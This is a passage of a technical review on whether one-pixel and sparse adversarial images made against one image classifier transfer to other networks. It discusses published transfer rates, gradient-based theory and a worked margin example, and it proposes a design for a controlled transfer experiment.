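| 6 levels | 28.5% | 12.5% |
| 12 levels | 61.5% | 30.0% |
| 18 levels | 81.5% | 46.5% |
| 24 levels | 90.0% | 59.0% |

The transfer rate for a third pair of networks rose from 13.5% to 67.0%. Larger changes transferred better, but this may have little to do with the evolutionary search. With a limit of 24 levels, the median number of queries was one for every source network, so at least half of the attacks succeeded with the first set of random stripes, before evolution had adapted anything to the source. If those images also fool another network, both networks are probably sensitive to stripes.

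The results at 6 levels are more informative about transfer. The median attack at that limit took 211 queries on ResNet-50 and 77 on VGG-16, so most pictures had gone through some selection. Transfer rates were also lowest at that limit.

Examples from these dense evolutionary attacks can fool other networks, but the attacks change the whole image, so they are not evidence of how often a one-pixel example would do so.

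### Twenty pixels, and a receiving network more fragile than the source

Zhong and Liu's transfer measurement is the closest to the one-pixel attack in both pixel budget and type of search. They tested transfer with 20 pixels and included Sparse-RS, which is score-based like the one-pixel attack. Sparse-RS examples made on ResNet-18 fooled ResNet-18 itself on 33.0% of pictures and VGG11 on 37.4%.

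The 33.0% success rate on the source network is surprisingly low and would be more typical of a network trained to resist sparse attacks. With the same budget on CIFAR-10, Sparse-RS reduced an ordinary network's robust accuracy to 0.0%.

Transfer alone cannot explain why VGG11 mislabelled as many as 37.4% of the pictures. ResNet-18, the source model, mislabelled 33.0%, so at least 4.4% of the pictures fooled VGG11 without fooling ResNet-18.

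The two rates alone don't determine how many pictures fooled both networks. If 330 of 1,000 pictures fooled ResNet-18 and 374 fooled VGG11, the 374 could include all of the 330 or none of them. The transfer rate from ResNet-18 to VGG11 could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

If success on ResNet-18 were unrelated to success on VGG11, VGG11 would mislabel 37.4% of the pictures that fooled ResNet-18, the same share as of the rest, and about 123 pictures would fool both networks. If 200 fooled both, VGG11 would mislabel 61% of the pictures that fooled ResNet-18 but only 26% of those that did not. That difference would suggest that examples that work on ResNet-18 are more likely to work on VGG11, although some pictures may be easy to attack on both networks.

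VGG11 may also be sensitive to any 20 extreme pixels, regardless of their position. The random changes in Modas and colleagues' study affected VGG16 more than the other networks, and VGG16 was also the easiest receiving network to fool in almost all of He and colleagues' tests. VGG11 belongs to the same family, so a high fooling rate on it is weaker evidence of transfer than the same rate on a more robust network.

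### One-pixel images and recent results

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a transfer rate for images made with the one-pixel attack. Su and colleagues, Vargas and Su, and Roith and colleagues each attacked more than one network, but none reported testing images made against one network on another.

The smallest pixel budget with a measured transfer rate for image-specific perturbations seems to be 20 pixels, in Zhong and Liu's work. The next smallest is 30 to 40 pixels, in Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's local search, which they tested for transfer only on modified copies of the source network. DEceit's universal perturbation used ten pixels, but its figures are too unclear to establish a transfer rate.

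*Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) is the only study found from 2025 and 2026 that focuses on sparse transfer, and it continues the work on generators. Its pixel limit applies to each image, which is stricter than He and colleagues' average over all images, so the two sets of rates are not directly comparable.

All the transfer rates here are for convolutional networks and, on MNIST, other simple models. The 2026 attacks on transformers, by Zhou and colleagues and in the Gradient-guided Random Search study, were run directly on the target networks, so they do not measure transfer. No transfer rate was found for one-pixel adversarial images, or for few-pixel ones from query-based searches, with a transformer as either the source or the target.

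## Why transfer was seldom measured, and what a test requires

In 2017, Su and colleagues searched for one-pixel attacks separately against each of three CIFAR-10 networks, but did not report testing whether images that fooled one network also fooled another. They had almost everything they needed for that test, including the trained networks and hundreds of altered images that had each fooled one of them. They also knew of attacks that rely on transfer, because they cite Papernot and colleagues' substitute attack as an earlier black-box method.

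### What the 2017 paper claimed

Su and colleagues claimed "generalized effectiveness" and wrote that the vulnerability is "generalized through different network structures as well as different image sizes". The mention of image sizes shows that they meant the method works on different networks, not that the same altered image fools them all, because a researcher can't test an altered 32×32 CIFAR-10 image directly on AlexNet, which expects 227×227 photographs and sorts them into different classes.

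"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" compared its networks by class. The exceptions to the usual symmetry between classes differed between networks. For example, the attack could easily turn ships into other classes but could not easily turn other classes into ships.

This comparison uses totals for whole classes, and we can learn little from them about individual pictures. Two networks could each mislabel 20 altered ships as airplanes without any one picture fooling both, and their totals could differ even if many pictures fooled both.

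Transfer is also missing from the paper's plans for future work. These include better search algorithms, networks that evolve their own structure, and attacks on speech and language systems.

### A review of 32 one-pixel studies

Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, searched three databases for studies from October 2017 to February 2026 and selected 32. Their abstract lists transferability among the "persistent gaps" in the field, and one of their five research questions is what remains unknown about it. They refer readers to section 7.5 for the answer, but the paper has no section 7.5. They report no transfer rate for one-pixel images from any of the 32 studies.

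The review also has a table of the six types of measurement the studies used, none of which is transfer: success rate, classification accuracy, change in confidence, visual comparisons, success of defences, and running time or queries.

This is good evidence that transfer measurements are rare, but it can't prove that none exist. Morshed and colleagues could not obtain 25 of the 73 papers that looked relevant after screening, and they included only journal and conference papers. A transfer test could be in one of the missing papers or in an unpublished manuscript.

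They recommend comparing convolutional networks with transformers "under identical one-pixel attack settings". If the comparison ran a new search against each network, it would show which type is easier to attack, but not whether adversarial images found for one also fool the other.

### Attack programs that transfer

The review does credit one method, OPPSLA, with "high transferability", and mentions transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet18. It cites OPPSLA under three different reference numbers, which makes the claim hard to trace. The original paper, *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023), says in its abstract that OPPSLA's "programs are transferable to other classifiers", which is different from the claim a reader might take from the review.

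A program here is a set of instructions for running a one-pixel search. OPPSLA starts with a sketch, a program with some conditions left blank. It uses a classifier and a set of training pictures to try different ways of filling in the blanks, to find a version that needs few queries. The conditions can refer to the picture's pixels and the classifier's output. An invented example is "if this pixel lowered the true class's probability by more than 0.1, try its neighbours next".

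An attacker can develop such a program on VGG-16 and then run it on ResNet18. The program still has to query ResNet18 about candidate changes to each picture, and it may choose a different pixel from the one that fooled VGG-16. It needs fewer queries because it already encodes where to look first, but this doesn't show whether a picture that fooled VGG-16 would fool ResNet18 without further search.

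Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen contrast their programs with earlier one-pixel attacks, which "run from scratch on every classifier and input". Researchers usually apply the method to a new network in this way, without reusing the old images.

### Why researchers may have left it out

These papers record the researchers' assumptions, measurements and claims, but not why they didn't test transfer, so their reasons can only be inferred.

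One likely reason transfer was seldom measured is that the papers assumed the attacker could query the model directly. An attacker with that access doesn't need images made on another model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) instead assumes the attacker cannot query the model at all and so depends on transfer. But direct access cannot be the whole explanation, because Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan also assumed it for their local search and still ran a short transfer test.

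Reporting habits probably mattered too. According to Morshed and colleagues, good one-pixel evaluations generally report success rate, queries or running time, visual similarity and change in confidence. A paper could report all of these without testing transfer. There is less evidence that studies competed on query counts, since their table lists only three studies that reported running time or queries, compared with 16 that reported success rate.

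Researchers also tend to associate transfer with other kinds of attack. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes single-pixel and few-pixel attacks as offering fine control, but credits attacks that alter a whole patch or the image's frequencies (its coarse and fine patterns) with better efficiency or transferability. Someone mainly interested in transfer would therefore have had little reason to start with one-pixel attacks.

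The computation required is a much weaker explanation. One-pixel searches take many network evaluations and often fail, but testing a successful image on another network takes only one. On the standard CIFAR-10 pictures, Su and colleagues' untargeted searches produced 113, 176 and 157 successes on the three networks. Testing all 446 images on the other two networks would have taken 892 evaluations, while finding a single adversarial image on the Kaggle pictures took at least 12,400 on average. The small number of successes would have made the transfer rates imprecise, but a test was still possible.

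Other researchers could have run the test if they had the images or could easily recreate them. Morshed and colleagues judged 28 of the 32 studies reproducible but found full code for only two. Recreating the images may therefore have meant rebuilding the networks and repeating the searches, a lot of work to measure a transfer rate that might be close to zero.

Researchers may also have thought that success on several networks was general enough. The wording of the 2017 paper fits this explanation, but it does not show that Su and colleagues considered a transfer test and decided against it. Some researchers may also have tried one, found little transfer and not published the result, but there is no evidence for or against this.

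### Why transfer is probably low

Demontis and colleagues measure transfer by the increase in the receiving model's loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. If the loss changes roughly in a straight line near the original picture, an attack limited to an L2 length of $\varepsilon$ raises it by about

$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert_2\,\cos\theta,$$

where $\nabla\ell$ is the receiving model's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An attack with a cosine of 0.5 is half as effective as one of the same length made directly on the receiving model.

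The formula gives two reasons why transfer rates differ. A receiving model with large gradients is easier to fool whatever the source, and a source model produces more effective images when its gradients resemble the receiving model's. Demontis and colleagues add that transfer also depends on how much the source model's loss would change if it were trained on different data. If the loss would change a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk that even a retrained copy lacks. Their experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces supported the theory.

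The estimate of transfer based on the angle between two networks' gradients was derived for gradient attacks, so it is only a rough guide to one-pixel images. It relies on a straight-line approximation, and a colour change of more than 100 levels may be too large for that. The change also involves only three of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, so the angle between the full gradients may be a poor predictor of whether it transfers. If the two networks disagree about that pixel, no other changed pixels can offset the disagreement, as they can in a dense change.

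The search probably makes this worse. It tests thousands of changes and keeps the one that works best on the source network, which favours changes that exploit that network's quirks. Vargas and Su found that moving a successful pixel by one place made the attack fail about two times in three, even on the same network. If such a small move usually breaks the attack, retraining the network might break it too.

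### Stopping at the boundary

Many attacks stop as soon as they succeed. Croce and Hein's CornerSearch, for example, raises the number of changed pixels only until the label changes. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, measured how much stopping early can affect transfer for dense attacks. They trained copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, using two common methods, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. They then made adversarial images on one copy and tested them on another, counting only pictures that both copies had classified correctly. The lengths in the table assume colour values from 0 to 1.

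| Attack | Average L2 length, SGD | Transfer rate, SGD | Average L2 length, Adam | Transfer rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.41 | 89.89% | 1.43 | 98.19% |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.18 | 3.85% | 0.14 | 3.13% |
| Carlini and Wagner, κ = 30 | 0.99 | 82.91% | 0.27 | 25.08% |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 5.52% | 0.28 | 3.65% |

The two attacks that stop near the decision boundary, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0, transferred on only 3% to 6% of pictures, even though the networks had the same structure and training method. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute this to low confidence in the wrong class and to changes tailored to one network. They chose not to raise that confidence for DeepFool's images because DeepFool is designed to find a small change.

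The Adam results help to separate confidence from perturbation size, which rose together in Carlini and Wagner's own experiment. Their attack with κ = 30 made perturbations of almost the same average length as DeepFool's (0.27 and 0.28), but its high-confidence images transferred about seven times as often. The attacks also differ in other ways, so confidence may not account for the whole difference.

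The same κ may not be comparable across networks. With κ = 30, the attack needed much smaller changes on the Adam-trained copies than on the SGD-trained ones, and the images made on the Adam-trained copies transferred much less often. Those copies may have produced larger logits, which would have made a lead of 30 easier to reach.

One-pixel changes are not especially short in L2 length. Changing each of a pixel's three colour values by 123 levels, the lowest CIFAR-10 average in Su and colleagues' final text, gives an L2 length of about 0.84 on this scale. That is twice the DeepFool average for the SGD-trained networks and not far below the average for κ = 30.

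But the successful images in Su and colleagues' untargeted searches on the standard test set had average confidences of only 54% to 60%. If the wrong class has 60% and the true class has the other 40%, the wrong class leads by 0.4 in logits. If the other 40% is spread evenly over all nine remaining classes, the lead is 2.6. Both leads are closer to κ = 0 than to κ = 30. If one-pixel images behave like the dense ones in TREND, most should fail to fool a second network.

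### A worked example

Suppose a picture has a margin of 1 on both the source and the receiving model. Call the amount by which a change lowers a model's margin the change's gain on that model, and suppose the gain on the receiving model is on average half the gain on the source. This would happen, for example, if the two gains had a correlation of 0.5 and each had a mean of zero and the same variance over all possible changes.

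| Attack | Gain on source | Source margin afterwards | Expected gain on receiving model | Expected receiving margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops just past the boundary | 1.05 | −0.05 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Has five times the gain | 5.25 | −4.25 | 2.625 | −1.625 |

The first attack barely succeeds on the source model and removes only about half the margin on the receiving model. The second should fool both, even though the two models agree no more closely than before.

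Actual gains vary around these averages, so the first attack will sometimes transfer. If its gains follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, it transfers about 17% of the time. If the second attack's standard deviation is also five times as large, at 2.5, that attack transfers about 74% of the time.

A single pixel may not be able to produce five times the gain, because its colour values must stay between 0 and 255. The attacker could instead change five pixels, each with a gain of 1.05 on the source. If the pixels' effects add up and the differences between the two models' responses to each pixel are independent, some of those differences cancel out. The standard deviation of the total difference is then about 1.1 instead of 2.5, and the attack transfers about 93% of the time.

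In this example, changing more pixels improves transfer only if the attacker uses them to push the image further past the boundary. If CornerSearch needs five pixels for a total gain of 1.05, the expected gain on the receiving model is still 0.525. Attacks with larger pixel budgets can therefore transfer poorly if they stop at the first wrong label.

The figures in this example are invented. The receiving model's margin matters as much as the gain. If that margin were 3 instead of 1, even the attack with five times the gain would fail on average.

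### When a robustness test does not need transfer

A researcher measuring one network's robustness can reasonably ignore transfer, because an image that fools only that network still shows a weakness in it.

This argument holds for a developer testing their own model, and for an attacker who can send it thousands of queries. It also holds when comparing two networks' robustness, if the search is equally thorough on both. Morshed and colleagues recommend that digital systems, such as cloud services that analyse medical images, be shown to resist changes an attacker could make to a digital file. The right test of that resistance is a direct attack on the service's own model.

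The reason for not measuring transfer no longer holds when a claim involves an attacker who can't query the model, or one altered picture that could fool many systems. Attacking different networks separately also can't show that they share a weakness.

Attacking each model separately gives an upper limit on transfer. If a thorough search finds that only 20% of pictures have any one-pixel change that fools the receiving model, then at most 20% can have one that fools both models. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to 20%.

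### Choosing the pictures and networks

A transfer test should use only pictures that both models classify correctly, as Ravikumar and colleagues did, so that existing mistakes don't count as transfer.

The altered pixel also has to reach the second model intact. The researcher should round its colours to whole numbers before checking that the picture fools the source model, and save the picture without lossy compression. Morshed and colleagues report that compression, resizing or denoising can weaken or remove the effect of a one-pixel change. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually take pictures of the same size, so resizing is not a problem. ImageNet networks often take different sizes, so resizing could partly explain a low transfer rate between them.

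The easiest place to look for transfer is between retrained copies of one network. In TREND, different starting weights did not affect transfer, but different architectures reduced it considerably. The optimizer also mattered. With κ = 30, 88.31% of the images made on an SGD-trained ResNet18 transferred to an Adam-trained one, but only 14.88% transferred in the other direction.

A one-pixel test should therefore include retrained copies, copies trained with another method, and networks with other architectures. If the images rarely transfer even between retrained copies, they probably won't transfer well to a different architecture. At least one network should be a vision transformer, since Morshed and colleagues found that none of the 32 studies had measured how well transformers resist one-pixel changes. Each network should serve as both source and target, because some are easier to fool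 than others.

### Random changes as a control

Some altered pictures will fool a second network by chance. This is especially likely when the attack succeeds by changing only one pixel, because a picture that one pixel can push across one network's decision boundary may also lie close to another's. Su and colleagues suggested that many vulnerable pictures lie near the boundaries of several classes. If so, almost any change to them might fool a second network.

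The control should therefore use the same pictures that fooled the source model. For each one, the researcher makes many copies of the original, changes one random pixel in each to a random colour, and records the share of copies that fool the receiving model. Su and colleagues' random control instead counted a picture as fooled if any of its random changes succeeded. That would be an unfair comparison for a transferred image, which gets only one try.

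A second control would keep the successful colour but move the pixel to a random position. If the moved pixel fooled the receiving model as often as the original did, the model would be reacting to the colour wherever it appeared. If the original fooled it much more often, the two networks would seem to share a weakness at or near that position.

On small pictures, running CornerSearch's scan of eight extreme colours at every position on both networks could provide even more information. It would show how closely the effects of the same changes agree between the networks, which the worked example had to assume, and how often a randomly chosen extreme change fools the receiving model. For 500 pictures, the scan takes about 4.1 million evaluations per network, or about seven minutes at 10,000 pictures a second.

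### Going past the boundary and adding pixels

To measure the effect of stopping early, the researcher can save the first image in each search that changes the label, then continue the search on the source model for its full number of generations and save the image with the most negative margin. Both images have the same number of changed pixels, so a higher transfer rate for the later one would suggest that going further past the boundary helps. Its colour may also have changed more, so the study should report the size of that change.

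The study should also report the margin in logits on the source model, before and after the attack. Probabilities are less useful because they bunch up near 100%, where a large increase in the margin hardly changes them. Dividing the gain by the original margin would make networks with different logit scales easier to compare.

The researcher should repeat the test with several pixel budgets, such as 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20. At each budget, the search should continue after the label changes. Otherwise, the extra pixels may only move images that are harder to attack just past the decision boundary.

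A larger pixel budget also changes which pictures count toward the transfer rate. Suppose an attack fools the source model on 100 pictures with one pixel and on 400 with five. The extra 300 pictures were harder to attack on the source and may be harder to attack on the receiving model too. The transfer rate could then fall even if five-pixel changes transfer better on every picture. To avoid this problem, the study can report one rate for all the attack's successes on the source at each budget and another for only the pictures on which it fooled the source at every budget.

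### How many images the test needs

Suppose someone had taken the 113 altered pictures that fooled Su and colleagues' All Convolutional Network and tested them on another network that classified the originals correctly, and 10 of them had fooled it. The transfer rate would be 8.8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 16%.

Testing 113 pictures would be enough to rule out a high transfer rate, but it might not distinguish transfer from chance. If random changes fooled the receiving model on 5% of the same pictures, they would fool it on 10 or more of the 113 about 6% of the time. If none of the 113 attacks had transferred, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

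Measuring a transfer rate near 9% to within about two percentage points takes roughly 775 images on which the attack succeeded. At the 22.60% success rate on the All Convolutional Network, a researcher would have to attack about 3,430 images, which is feasible because the standard test set has 10,000. A transfer rate of 8.8% would mean about 69 transfers, far more than the 39 expected if random changes worked 5% of the time.

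Even if every search used the full 40,000 evaluations, attacking those pictures on one source network would take 137 million evaluations. At 10,000 evaluations a second, that would take less than four hours.
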